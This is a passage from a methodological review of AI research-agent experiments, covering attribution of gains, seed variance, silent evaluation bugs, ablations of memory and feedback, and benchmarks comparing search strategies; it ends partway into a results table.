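Accuracy rose by 26.92 points over both CIFAR-10 phases, and 79.5% of that gain came from trial 1, which added a feedforward layer (a small network that processes the output of attention) to each channel-attention block. Changes to the training settings contributed another 9.6% of the gain, and no other single idea contributed more than 3%.

This reflects the starting recipe as much as the agent. Nearly every transformer has feedforward layers, and the baseline lacked them in these blocks. Trial 1 is also logged as a configuration change, so the option already existed in the researchers' code and the agent turned it on. That was the right thing to try first, but if the baseline had started with the option on, the reported improvement would have been four fifths smaller.

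The 79.5% also depends on the order of the trials. In trial 39, the agent tested a deep network with no feedforward layers, and accuracy fell by only 1.07 points from the best score so far. By then the network had other improvements that could provide much of the same benefit. Adding up gains in trial order therefore credits early changes with improvements that later changes could also have supplied. A fairer attribution would report both how much each kept change added when the agent made it and how much the final recipe loses without it.

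The small gains may not be real. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), two CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their random seed can differ by more than one point of accuracy, even after long training. Of the 23 changes the agent kept on CIFAR-10, 15 gained less than 0.2 points. Results from the agent's training setup may have varied less between runs than those in that experiment, but Safdar and Saadeldin did not have the budget to repeat every accepted change with several seeds.

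The ImageNet result has the same weakness. The two kept changes added 0.14 and 0.12 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an experiment by Picard with 50 seeds of a standard ImageNet network, in which the standard deviation was 0.1 points and the gap between best and worst was 0.5. With that much variation, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about as much as either change gained. The total gain of 0.26 is also the best outcome of 17 attempts, which makes luck a more likely explanation.

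### Did the literature make the agent bolder?

In phase 1, two of the 42 trials (5%) changed code and the rest changed only configuration. In phase 1b, after the agent gained access to research papers, 16 of 21 trials (76%) changed code. Safdar and Saadeldin call this difference the sharpest quantitative signal in the study.

At the same time, the researchers also authorised code editing, rewrote the brief to encourage new mechanisms, and required the agent to cite a source for every hypothesis or label it as its own extrapolation. Any of these changes could have raised the share of code changes, and permission to edit code is the most obvious candidate. It is unclear when that permission began, since the table of phases lists code editing among the phase 1 tools and two phase 1 trials changed code. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes. Four short runs, one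 for each combination of access to papers and permission to edit code, would have done much to separate them.

The categories also make the shift look larger than it was. Judging by the one-line descriptions, about half of the phase 1 trials altered the network itself, for example by adding a fourth stage or changing the depth, but they count as configuration because they used existing options. Some of the code changes only adjusted a number. In trials 41 and 63, the agent changed the starting value of the same scaling factor in opposite directions, but the first change is logged as configuration and the second as code.

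The content of the proposals did change. Safdar and Saadeldin count two new mechanisms in phase 1 and eight in phase 1b, which had half as many trials. Access to papers, or whatever else caused the shift, gave the agent a wider range of ideas and let it improve again after twelve failures in a row. The gains did not get larger, averaging 0.19 points per kept change, compared with 0.29 in phase 1 excluding the first trial.

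### Why a keep-or-discard rule makes any agent look greedy

A keep-or-discard rule is greedy, so it can miss two changes that help only together. Suppose the best network scores 95.0%. Change A alone gives 94.8%, change B alone gives 94.9%, and the two together would give 95.6%. The agent tries A, sees a lower score and restores the old version. It then tries B and restores the old version again. It can reach 95.6% only by proposing both changes in one trial, and the two failures give it no reason to do so.

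The rule also makes every trial a variation on the current best version, so an adventurous agent will leave behind a chain of survivors much like a cautious agent's. Safdar and Saadeldin's instructions reinforced this by allowing one working copy and one job at a time. They conclude that the workflow caused most of the greedy behaviour they saw. (Greedy search can still be a good choice when improvements are plentiful, an idea that *FML-bench* (2026) puts to the test.)

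They also think some of the caution came from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent would make several small proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. In phase 3, after its second kept change, it tried five narrow variations of the same mechanism, and all five failed. During these attempts it wrote notes telling itself to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation.

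The largest failure in the log fits this account less well. Trial 8 of phase 3 lost 14.72 points, and the next trial introduced a mechanism new to the project and was kept. That trial built on the same general layout, so it could also be counted as a retreat. Testing the pattern would require defining "bold" and "incremental" before reading the outcomes, then counting what followed each bold failure.

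*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., 2026) provides better evidence that the model contributes. It ran coding agents on long optimization tasks with a harness that let them edit and submit as they liked, without forcing them to return to the best version. It then had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, and used those judgements to map the submissions for each of five tasks. Submissions from one run mostly stayed in one region of the map. The forced-return rule therefore can't be the whole explanation, although seeing its scores also gives an agent reason to stay near its best result.

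### Findings that reversed and ideas the agent left alone

Three settings that hurt on CIFAR-10 helped on CIFAR-100:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends pairs of training images and their labels) | Removing it, along with a related method, gained 0.68 points | Adding a mild version gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing (makes the target answers slightly less certain) | Removing it gained 0.13 | Adding it gained 0.30 |
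| Stochastic depth (skips layers at random during training) | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it cost 0.60 |

All three discourage a network from memorising its training images. The CIFAR-100 network was almost four times as large and had a tenth as many images per class, so it plausibly needed more of this. But the network size, the data and parts of the training procedure changed together, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. The agent carried its old settings into the new phase without comment and rechecked them only after a human prompted it. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend attaching to each finding the conditions under which the agent tested it. An evaluation could then report how many findings survived a change of scale, which would be more useful than the number of changes the agent kept.

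The agent also skipped directions listed in the brief. It never proposed on its own to distill knowledge from a larger network, train on a gradually harder curriculum, use sparse channel attention, or check results with several random seeds. Omitting repeated seeds is the most serious of these, because they would have shown how many of its small gains were noise. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the pattern to success-chasing, in which the agent proposes whatever resembles its latest accepted change. A final score doesn't show what an agent ignored, so the evaluation also needs a list of the suggested directions and the trials that tested each one.

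### 10,469 experiments on dashcam videos

Li's archive is a hundred times larger and comes from a more restricted search. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for the best way to detect collisions in 1,500 dashcam videos, half of which show a crash or a near miss. Each experiment combined a backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers), a temporal encoder that relates the frames to each other, and settings for pooling, loss and training. The agents chose from a fixed set of 108,000 combinations, and a typical trial took between three and ten minutes on one GPU.

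The score is average precision (AP), which measures how well a model ranks the dangerous videos above the safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. Both agents saw a shared leaderboard of the 20 best configurations. Their winning combination was V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, with an encoder called Zipformer. According to Li, no human had suggested that pairing.

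Li wanted to know whether the agents had searched for better architectures or had merely tuned hyperparameters, and answered with an analysis of variance. It sorts the experiments into groups that share a backbone and an encoder, then computes

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (x_i − m)²,

where x_i is the score of one experiment, m is the overall mean, m_g is the mean of group g and n_g is the number of experiments in it. The top of the fraction captures differences between architectures, and the bottom captures all the variation. For 838 experiments run after the last bug fix, η² was 0.94. Li concludes that architecture explains 94% of the variation in performance and hyperparameters explain 6%.

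### What the 94% depends on

Including a bad enough architecture will make the choice of architecture look decisive, because it raises the share of variance that architecture explains. In an invented example, two backbones average 0.90 and 0.60, and within each one the settings make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. With equal numbers of experiments, architecture explains 98% of the variance. If the weaker backbone averaged 0.88 instead, architecture would explain 20%, although the settings would matter exactly as much as before.

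Li's own figures move in the same way:

- When Li takes ten experiments from each group, so that large groups no longer dominate, the share falls from 94% to 50%.
- Within 2,039 experiments that all used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explains 3.5%.
- Automated hyperparameter sweeps made up 7.6% of all experiments but 13% of the top 100.
- In a leaderboard quoted from the agents' prompt, the top four entries share the same backbone, encoder and type of loss.

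Choosing V-JEPA 2 was clearly important. Once the agents had chosen it, most of the difference between a good result and a slightly better one came from factors other than the choice of encoder.

Researchers studying hyperparameter search had found this problem earlier. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports that a few configurations with very high errors distorted the importance shares, and recommends computing the shares from the best configurations only. Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) developed a method for doing so in *PED-ANOVA*. They tested it on a function of four variables in which the most important variable overall becomes the least important near the optimum.

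The agents' instructions probably raised the share further. The quoted prompt requires at least one idea per round to use a backbone other than V-JEPA 2. Agents that followed it kept adding weaker groups to the archive long after they had found the best backbone, and those groups add to the numerator of the share.

A high η² also does not show that the agents discover architectures. The value depends on the available options and the experiments sampled, so a program that picked combinations at random could also produce a high one. In Li's second test, a random procedure chose 31 experiments on another collection of collision videos. Architecture explained 75% of the variance, which Li takes as confirmation that the agents discover architectures, but randomly chosen experiments cannot show how an agent searches. To show how agents search, Li would have to classify what each proposal changed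 and compare the proportions with random choice.

### Measuring how widely the agents searched

Li also tracked configuration entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of experiments at a given time that use configuration c. It is zero if every experiment uses the same configuration and rises as experiments spread across more configurations. The entropy climbed to about 2.8, fell to 0.8 as the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, and later rose to 3.8. If Li used natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 16, two and 45 equally common configurations.

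Entropy is easy to compute from a log, and it shows this cycle, which a final score cannot. But Li attributes the second rise to prompt rules that forced the agents to diversify, so the entropy partly measures the prompt. It also weights all differences equally, so a new batch size counts as much as a new backbone. Li partly solves this by computing separate entropies for architecture and training settings.

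*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters when measuring the variety of edits by agents that can change code freely. The researchers followed loops on four language tasks for 500 iterations. The text of the edits stayed equally varied throughout, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70% as the agents kept editing different lines for the same few purposes. The researchers therefore compute entropy over nine categories of mechanism, fixed in advance using logs from other systems. A rule-based classifier and a language model agreed well on the categories (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). For a loop like autoresearch, entropy over these categories is a better measure than entropy over configurations.

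To compare the two agents, Li used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the agents' distributions of choices and M is their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M) measures how far P is from M. The result is zero for identical agents and log 2, about 0.69, for agents with no choices in common. In the archive it stayed at zero for the first 1,500 ideas, jumped to 0.48 when the second agent became active, and declined to about 0.13.

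The zero at the start means little if only one agent was working, because there was nothing to compare. A larger problem is that 78% of the experiments have no reliable record of which agent proposed them, because logging changed during the campaign. Li checked that the labelled experiments had a similar mix of encoders to the rest, but the shift Li plots is in backbones. The check also doesn't rule out that one agent's records went missing more often than the other's. The later decline could easily be real, since both agents were reading the same leaderboard. It remains unclear whether they ever specialised in a useful way.

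The innovation rate is the chance that the next experiment sets a new best score. Li fits it as t^(−0.34), where t is the number of experiments so far, so the chance roughly halves each time the total grows tenfold. If the scores were random draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that draw t beats all earlier ones would be 1/t, which shrinks tenfold over the same stretch. The agents' rate fell much more slowly, as it would if their proposals were improving. It would also fall slowly if something else kept pushing all the scores up, as happened in this campaign.

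### Four silent bugs and 64 loud ones

Near the end of the campaign, people found and fixed four faults in the software around the agents:

| Fault | Best AP |
|---|---|
| Evaluation used the wrong data split, so test data was contaminated | 0.8478 before the fix |
| The program ignored the requested loss function | 0.8851 after the fix |
| The program always used the same pooling method | 0.8962 after the fix |
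| Evaluation padded the videos differently from training | 0.9245 after the fix |

The best score rose by 0.077 in about three days, with a jump at each repair. The agents also made new proposals during those days, which may explain part of the gain, but measuring that part would require rerunning old configurations on the repaired code. Li accepts that the jumps inflate the full-campaign trends. The innovation rate of 0.34 includes the jumps, so it is inflated too.

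By Li's count, misconfigurations affected about 8,975 experiments, or 86% of the archive. For most of the campaign, the agents were therefore learning from scores produced by configurations other than the ones they had requested. An agent that tried a new loss function and saw no improvement would have dropped it because of a score from the wrong configuration. The abstract reports 10,469 experiments, but far fewer provide usable evidence. Only 1,337 records were fully parseable, and the main analysis of variance uses 838.

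The system was good at fixing crashes. When an experiment crashed, a language model read the error message, wrote a patch and put the job back in the queue. In 52 of 64 cases (81%), the job ran after the first patch. Typical patches reduced the batch size to save memory or handled a missing file. Reducing the batch size also slightly changed the experiment the agent had proposed.

The four silent faults produced no error message, so this mechanism did not detect them. They were by far the more damaging of the two kinds of failure, and an 81% repair rate does not reveal them. A report on a long run should also state how many trials each silent fault affected before someone noticed it. Li suggests automatic tests that check whether the program uses the configuration it received. A simple version would run the same experiment with two loss functions and raise an alarm if the results were identical.

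### Two best scores that cannot both be the best

Li's abstract gives 0.9245 as the AP of the winning configuration. It also reports that the agents' search reached 0.985 after 50 experiments, against 0.965 for random search, and that the fitted curve levels off at 0.994. A best-so-far score can't go down, so a search that reached 0.985 cannot finish at 0.9245 on the same measure.

The abstract does not explain the difference or say which videos each score comes from. The most likely explanation is that 0.9245 is a test score and 0.985 a validation score, since Li's methods section describes scoring experiments on validation videos and reporting a separate test score for the top configurations. If so, the comparison with random search uses the same 177 validation videos that guided the search. Rankings on the validation and test videos agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.71, so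 a 0.02 lead on the validation videos might not hold on the test videos.

### What one unrepeated run can establish

Every proposal after the first few depends on earlier results, and neither team repeated its campaign from the start. Each study therefore supplies only one observation for a question such as "how soon do agents get stuck?", even with ten thousand trials.

One run can show that something is possible, such as an agent keeping a research project going for ten weeks, or two capable models both missing a fault in the evaluation over thousands of experiments. One run can also refute a general claim. One agent improved again after twelve straight failures, so such a streak does not prove that the useful ideas have run out.

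A single run cannot show how often these things happen, and repeated runs of other systems suggest that results vary a lot. On one programming task, Cai and colleagues started the same agent eight times from the same point. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. A researcher who saw only the weakest run would have reported that the agent stalls early on this task.

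Some features of a run are more repeatable than others. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), gains from ordinary engineering, such as a stronger backbone, recurred in every run. On the PFDelta benchmark, the gain depended on an unusual reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that a team of agents found similar broad strategies in repeated runs but chose different models and implementations, and the final scores differed.

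By that standard, the feedforward layer in trial 1 would probably turn up again in a second run of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, and so would V-JEPA 2 in a second dashcam campaign. The stalling point, the retreats after failure and the divergence between two agents are much less certain to recur. The median run in the ten-week project took about two and a half hours, so checking the stalling point by repeating all 42 trials of phase 1 would have taken only roughly 100 GPU-hours out of 2,400.

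## Experiments that remove roles, memory or feedback

A loop can keep improving its best-so-far score without learning anything. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of beating a target, the chance that at least one of N attempts beats it is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 54% for 15 attempts and almost 100% for 200. The best-so-far curve can therefore look the same whether the agent learns from its results or keeps guessing while the harness saves the best guess. To tell the two apart, researchers run ablations, in which they remove one part of the system, such as the record of earlier trials, and leave the rest unchanged.

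*When Does Feedback Help?* (2026), which examines automated experiments on electric currents through cell membranes, separates three questions: whether feedback changes what the system does next, whether it improves the outcome, and whether the learned method beats a simpler way of adapting. The first two need separate answers because an agent can react to every result without improving the outcome.

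### Four arrangements of 200 trials

Ning and colleagues ran three control searches on Parameter Golf, each with 200 trials and the same starting recipe. One used ten agents with identical prompts, another used a single generalist, and the third kept the ten specialists from the main search but removed their lineage. They compared each control with the first 200 trials of the main search.

| Arrangement | Best bits per byte | Keeps | Trials over the evaluation budget | Effective proposal count |
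|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with lineage | 1.0731 | 16 | 19.0% | 134.8 |
| Ten identical agents | 1.0745 | 10 | 59.0% | 41.1 |
| One generalist | 1.0754 | 14 | not reported | 61.9 |
| Ten specialists without lineage | 1.0774 | 3 | 61.5% | 121.7 |

Removing the lineage reduced performance the most. The specialists without it improved the score by 0.0036, less than half the 0.0079 gained with it. They reached their best score at trial 75 and then ran 125 more trials without a keep. Only two of the ten roles produced a keep, compared with eight with the lineage.

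The harness removed the leaderboard, the summary of earlier hypotheses and the list of recent trials from the prompt. It also disabled the tools for reading earlier code and blocked shell commands that would open the log files. Without that block, much of the removed history would have leaked through the logs, because in the search with lineage, more than half of the shell commands that Ning and colleagues could analyse accessed those files.

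The agents still had their background documents, the best score so far and the code that produced it, so every success carried over to later agents through the code. But the agents no longer knew what had failed, by how much or why. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing about past failures, not the value of feedback as a whole.

Much of the damage came from trials that exceeded the 600 seconds allowed for evaluation. The best recipe already used nearly all of that time. Ning and colleagues explain the 61.5% overrun rate by noting that only the list of recent trials carried this information between sessions. But the ten identical agents had the list and still overran in 59% of their trials. Overruns became less common only when the agents had both the lineage and separate roles. Perhaps the identical agents read the same record, reached the same conclusion and concentrated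 on the same time-consuming part of the recipe.

Without the overruns, at most 162 trials remain for the specialists with lineage, 82 for the identical agents and 77 for the specialists without lineage. About 10%, 12% and 4% of these trials, respectively, became keeps. By this rough count, among ideas that fitted the time limit, the identical agents' were as good as those of the specialists with lineage. An extra arm could have tested agents without lineage with one addition to their prompt, the current evaluation time. If that had recovered most of the missing keeps, a single line in the prompt could have replaced much of the lineage.

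The generalist wasted trials differently. Of its 200 trials, 35 were variations on one idea, and 32 of those crashed before reaching a GPU. Evidently, an agent with a record of failures may not act on it.

Ning and colleagues report only one run of each arrangement, and Cai and colleagues' eight identical starts varied enough to call for caution. The gap between the specialists with and without lineage is 0.0043, more than half of the better arm's total gain, and luck probably does not explain all of that gap. Luck could much more easily explain the 0.0014 gap between the specialists and the identical agents. In an older pair of 91-trial runs, specialists also beat a generalist, by seven keeps to three, but those runs differed in other ways, including the version of the harness.

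### Trials per hour

Ten agents can run experiments at the same time, so a comparison with equal numbers of trials hides a large difference in speed. Ning and colleagues describe the number of trials per hour as

T(N) = N · η / τ,

where N is the number of agents, τ is the time one trial takes (including training, evaluation, queueing and logging) and η is the parallel efficiency. They calculate η by dividing the measured rate of N agents by N times the rate of one agent. The generalist completed 2.26 trials per hour and the specialists 18.15, so η = 18.15 / 22.6 ≈ 0.80. The identical agents completed 16.79 per hour, which gives 0.74. The efficiency is below 1 because the agents share GPUs, a queue and a log file that only one of them can write to at a time.

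At these rates, 200 trials take the specialists 11 hours and the generalist 88. After 11 hours, the generalist would have submitted about 25 trials. The specialists' lead is therefore much larger under a deadline than under a fixed computing budget. When both run the same number of trials, the generalist has an advantage because it can read each result before choosing the next experiment, while ten parallel agents often have to choose before the others' results arrive.

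Trials per hour can also be misleading, since a crash before training counts as a trial and takes almost no time. Keeps per hour avoid this problem, and are about 1.5 for the specialists, 0.8 for the identical agents and 0.16 for the generalist.

### Counting different ideas

The last column of the table estimates how many different ideas each arrangement tried. Ning and colleagues compared the one-sentence hypotheses by their words, giving more weight to unusual words. Each hypothesis joined the most similar existing cluster if the similarity was at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise started a new cluster. The effective proposal count is exp(H), where H is the entropy measure Li applied to configurations, but calculated from each cluster's share of the trials using natural logarithms.

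Suppose 200 trials fall into four clusters of 170, 10, 10 and 10. The shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so H ≈ 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587 and exp(H) ≈ 1.8. The agent tried four kinds of idea, but its trials were about as concentrated as if it had split them equally among 1.8 kinds. Four clusters of 50 would give 4, and 200 unrelated hypotheses would give 200.

If diversity explained the scores, the two orderings would match:

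| Rank | By effective proposal count | By best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialists with lineage | Specialists with lineage |
| 2 | Specialists without lineage | Identical agents |
| 3 | Generalist | Generalist |
| 4 | Identical agents | Specialists without lineage |

Diversity alone doesn't explain the scores. The identical agents had the least varied proposals but the second-best score, and the specialists without lineage came last despite having almost as much variety as the best-scoring agents. Diversity might still help agents that also know what has failed. Among the three arrangements with lineage, more diversity went with more keeps, but each was run only once, so this is weak evidence.

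The measure also depends on wording. A tokenizer specialist and an optimizer specialist use different vocabulary, so dividing the work into roles raises the cluster count even if each agent has only one idea. If two agents describe the same change in different words, their descriptions can also fall into separate clusters.

### Could independent attempts do as well?

None of the four arrangements tests pure sampling, because all of them build on the best code so far. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) makes the comparison with pure sampling on a different task, writing a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA. Smith's original agent followed an elaborate version of the scientific method. Before each attempt, it wrote down a hypothesis and a predicted score, and afterwards it had to explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores.

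Smith preregistered the main ablation and its tests, and added more arms later. Smith ran each of the ten kinds of loop ten times and compared their scores after 15 evaluated attempts. For the sampling comparison, Smith collected 202 independent attempts by the same model, using two of the loops' prompts. The best of 15 attempts drawn at random from either prompt's pool had an expected score of about 0.846.

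A loop without the scientific procedure averaged 0.846, the same as sampling. The loop with the full procedure averaged well below that, at 0.794, and used seven to eight times as many tokens as 15 independent attempts. Only a loop with a minimal prompt, which contained little more than the problem and the agent's last attempt, clearly beat both pools of independent attempts, averaging 0.890. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the pool that used the simpler prompt.

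Even the minimal loop's advantage disappeared on 53 real DNA datasets not used in the search. Its best program scored 0.874 on them, and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. Smith chose these programs by their scores on the real datasets, so the figures are the highest scores each method achieved, not those of the programs a user would have selected. A user choosing by the search metric would have passed over the best independent attempt, which had only a middling score on that metric.

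Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model learned in training. This goes further than the evidence, which comes from one model, one task and short runs. Ten runs per arm were also too few to rank most of the loops. The comparison with sampling is still valuable, and it takes little time when each trial lasts only minutes.

The experiment also bears on the predictions that Ning and colleagues collected. In the five arms where Smith's agents predicted a score range, 32% to 61% of results fell inside it, and the agents' predictions did not improve during a run. Removing the prediction step did not measurably lower the scores.

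Independent sampling does much worse on other problems. *LabBook* (2026) tests an agent that records its experiments and looks up the relevant ones before each new attempt. One task is to place points so that no three of them form a very small triangle. After 30 attempts the agent reached a score of 0.945, while independent attempts levelled off near 0.633. Putting the entire history into the prompt gave 0.889, so retrieving only the relevant records worked better than including them all. In Smith's task a single attempt was often good already, probably because the model had learned standard DNA methods in training, which left less room for feedback to improve the result.

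The effect of feedback can also be hard to detect when there are very few rounds of experiments. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) uses data from 36 protein assays to compare a model that repeatedly revised its recommendations with one that made a single recommendation. The model that revised scored 0.011 lower on a transformed correlation scale, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.007. Any benefit from the additional feedback was probably small, though this result does not prove that the two are equally good.

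### Giving the agent the wrong scores

Another test shuffles the scores in the list of past experiments but leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. A good score may then appear beside a bad experiment, so an agent that learns from feedback should do worse.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, shuffled the outcomes that an experiment-planning agent saw and concluded that the models they tested did not use the feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) got a different result on gene-editing screens, where removing the outcome labels lowered the performance of every language model tested. Newer models may be better at using results. The tests also differ, because shuffling gives the agent false information instead of just withholding the outcomes. Either way, findings about one generation of models need to be retested on the next.

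Chan and Mora Jimenez measured how far shuffled scores move an agent's next proposal. In Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), *Prior or Feedback?*, a language model had 20 trials to choose 12 settings for adapting a neural network to new physics equations. They defined the distance between two proposals as

d = (1/12) · (Σ |a_j − b_j| + number of categorical settings that differ),

where the sum covers the numerical settings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing the optimizer, for example, adds 1/12, or about 0.083.

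Any change to a prompt might alter the answer, so the researchers also tested rewriting the scores in another notation, such as 1.29e-2 for 0.0129, without changing their values. Shuffling the scores moved the next proposal 0.085 further than changing the notation did, a difference roughly equivalent to changing one categorical setting. Shuffling had the larger effect in all 18 search histories.

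So the agent responded to its results, but Chan and Mora Jimenez note that this does not show that the response was sensible or improved the final score. The model's starting knowledge clearly helped, since its first proposal, made before it saw any scores, typically beat 92% of randomly chosen configurations. A good first guess can therefore account for much of a high final score.

A shuffling test is weaker when parts of the system can still use the correct scores. *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the outcomes in one component of an optimization system while other components kept the true history. Over six pairs of runs, correct feedback improved the final score by 0.028 on average, but the interval ran from −0.023 to 0.085. The test could easily miss a real benefit because it had so few runs and the other components still had the correct scores.

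### Measurements that arrive during a slow experiment

An agent can also fail to use feedback because it schedules its experiments badly. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives agents a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. Each crop takes 180 days, and an agent that stops a crop early loses it. At the end, the agent recommends one set of climate settings, and a private evaluator tests them on held-out data by calculating the profit in three years of weather that the agent never saw.

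Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models and a numerical optimizer in a preregistered study of 48 sites with different plants, buildings and prices. Each language-model campaign split into two branches after the first planting decision. In one branch, the agent could read measurements such as temperature and growth while the crops were still in the ground. In the other, it saw only the totals for finished crops.

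| Method | Before experiments (€/m²) | Final, with measurements | Final, totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |
| Numerical optimizer | 29.34 | 33.62 | 34.34 |

The additional measurements helped none of the four methods. The logs show that in 94 to 100% of the campaigns with measurements, the language-model agents planted their next crop only after the first ones had finished and the totals were available. They treated the year as two batches, so readings taken during the first batch could not affect what they planted next. They could instead have left a compartment empty and planted it in mid-season.

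The optimizer did use the measurements when it planted two compartments in mid-season, and it gained nothing from them either. The agents may therefore have lost very little by neglecting the readings. The neglect still matters because the same habit could hurt results in a laboratory where early readings are more informative.

Ding and Feng also asked whether the agents gathered poor evidence or drew poor conclusions from it. They took the evidence from 64 campaigns and had each language model and the optimizer's recommendation method choose a policy from it. None of them did significantly better than the method that had collected the evidence. The optimizer's recommendation method had the largest average gain, €0.85 per square metre, which is much smaller than the optimizer's lead of €3.99 to €5.60 over the language models. So most of the problem probably lay in where the agents started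 and which crops they tried.

The optimizer began from a standard grower's setting worth €29.34, which the language models did not receive. This head start accounts for €3.98 of DeepSeek's €5.60 gap, but only €0.99 of GLM's €3.99 gap. The rest of that gap arose because GLM learned less during the year. Giving all the methods the same first setting would make the comparison fairer.

A software error also affected the first results by giving the optimizer and a prediction tool their inputs in the wrong order. After Ding and Feng fixed this and reran the affected campaigns, the optimizer's average rose from €31.10 to €33.62, and its lead over GLM grew from €1.43 to €3.99. The language models had also appeared significantly worse at reading the evidence in the original data, but that result disappeared after the fix. Ding and Feng published both versions, which was good practice and shows how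 much a bug in the baseline can change a conclusion about agents.

### Removing the source of research direction

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed a researcher's sense of which questions are worth asking from the research loop. Their agents trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. In one version, the agents consulted a program called kkanbu at four decision points, including the choice of the next experiment. Kkanbu answers questions using a stored profile of one researcher's views about good research. In the other version, the agents made these decisions using only a shared project description.

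In both versions, an agent had to fill in an experiment card before training, giving a prediction and the result that would prove it wrong, and it could not edit either afterwards. Agents refuted 20 of 27 completed hypotheses with kkanbu and 19 of 27 without it. In one trial, the robot's score rose by 2.6 points, which Autoresearch would have counted as a keep, but the agent recorded the hypothesis as false because the card required a rise of 3.

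The version without kkanbu achieved the highest weighted success rate from training alone, 90.96%, compared with 88.48% for the version with kkanbu. The version with kkanbu reached the highest rate overall, 92.43%, by adding a collision filter to an already trained robot. It chose the filter's setting from five candidates using the same obstacle densities that determined the final score, so the 92.43% is probably somewhat too high.

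The choice of experiments differed more than the scores did. Five experiments with kkanbu changed the robot's behaviour after training, and none of the 34 without it did. The stored profile lists adaptation after training as one of four areas to search, which makes this difference less surprising. Kkanbu relayed a human's suggestion, much as Safdar and Saadeldin's list of example directions did.

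Zhang and colleagues credit kkanbu with carrying lessons between parallel lines of research. Without it, seven of the eleven lines separately worked out that the expert demonstrations were limiting the robot's performance before one of them acted on this. The agents also retried one braking reward in four experiments. However, kkanbu's profile did not change during the run and it stored nothing between sessions, so the lessons must have reached it through other agents or the operator. A shared list of failed ideas might have worked just as well and would be much simpler to build.

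Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the experiment cards and fixed roles were enough to stop agents from chasing small score improvements, but the experiment cannot test that claim because both versions had these features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different researcher operated each version, so the comparison of directions cannot separate the effect of kkanbu from that of the operator. Having both researchers run both versions would have made it possible to estimate each effect.

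## Benchmarks that compare search strategies on equal terms

A search strategy is an agent's rules for choosing which earlier version to build on, what to remember and when to give up on an idea. Autoresearch keeps one version and accepts only improvements. Other agents grow trees of versions or evolve populations of programs. Published scores rarely show whether the strategy explains the difference between agents, because the agents usually also differ in model, editing tools and computing budget.

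### How unequal tools can look like a difference in strategy

The first version of *FML-bench*, from October 2025, shows how a comparison of search strategies can go wrong. Zou, Lam and colleagues ran three agents, each with its own tools, on eight machine learning tasks and concluded that agents exploring more varied ideas did better. But the least varied agent, Claude Code, completed only 7% of its 100 steps on average, mostly because it stopped on its own. Stopping early lowers both variety and scores, whatever the strategy. Another agent, AIDE, could edit only one file, and it never beat the baseline on two of the tasks.

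That version also reported the best test score from any step in any of three rounds, so an agent that completed more steps had more chances of a lucky result.

For the May 2026 version of *FML-bench*, the researchers gave every agent the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same infrastructure:

- **Code editor.** One call to the model turns the agent's instruction into an edit, so no agent gains from a better editing tool.
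- **Step.** One step is one run of the task's validation command. Planning and note-taking are free.
- **Held-out test.** The agent sees only validation scores. At the end, the harness takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once.
- **Score display.** Every agent reads its results in the same format.

With the shared editor, AIDE gained an average of 0.231 on one of the two tasks where it had gained nothing before, although the newer model may also have helped.

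The agents had the same step budget but used different numbers of tokens. The first version of The AI Scientist used 2.29 million tokens per run, and OpenEvolve, an open-source agent modelled on AlphaEvolve, used 0.93 million. An equal token budget would have allowed OpenEvolve more than twice as many steps as The AI Scientist.

### Eighteen tasks and six agents

The 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning. Five concern whether a system can be trusted: fairness, privacy, robustness, performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and unlearning (making a model forget something). The other five concern how it learns: from few examples, from unlabelled data, from a sequence of tasks, about cause and effect, and across many devices without pooling their data. Each task starts from a published method and its public code. In one, the agent must help a network learn new digits without forgetting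 the old ones. In another, the agent must make it harder to tell which photographs a network was trained on.

Every agent ran three rounds of 100 steps on every task, which makes 324 runs of about 30 hours each. Zou and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

normalized improvement = max(0, (agent's test score − baseline score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|).

For example, raising accuracy from 0.271 to 0.646 gives a difference of 0.375. The sign of the difference is reversed for tasks where a lower score is better.

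| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
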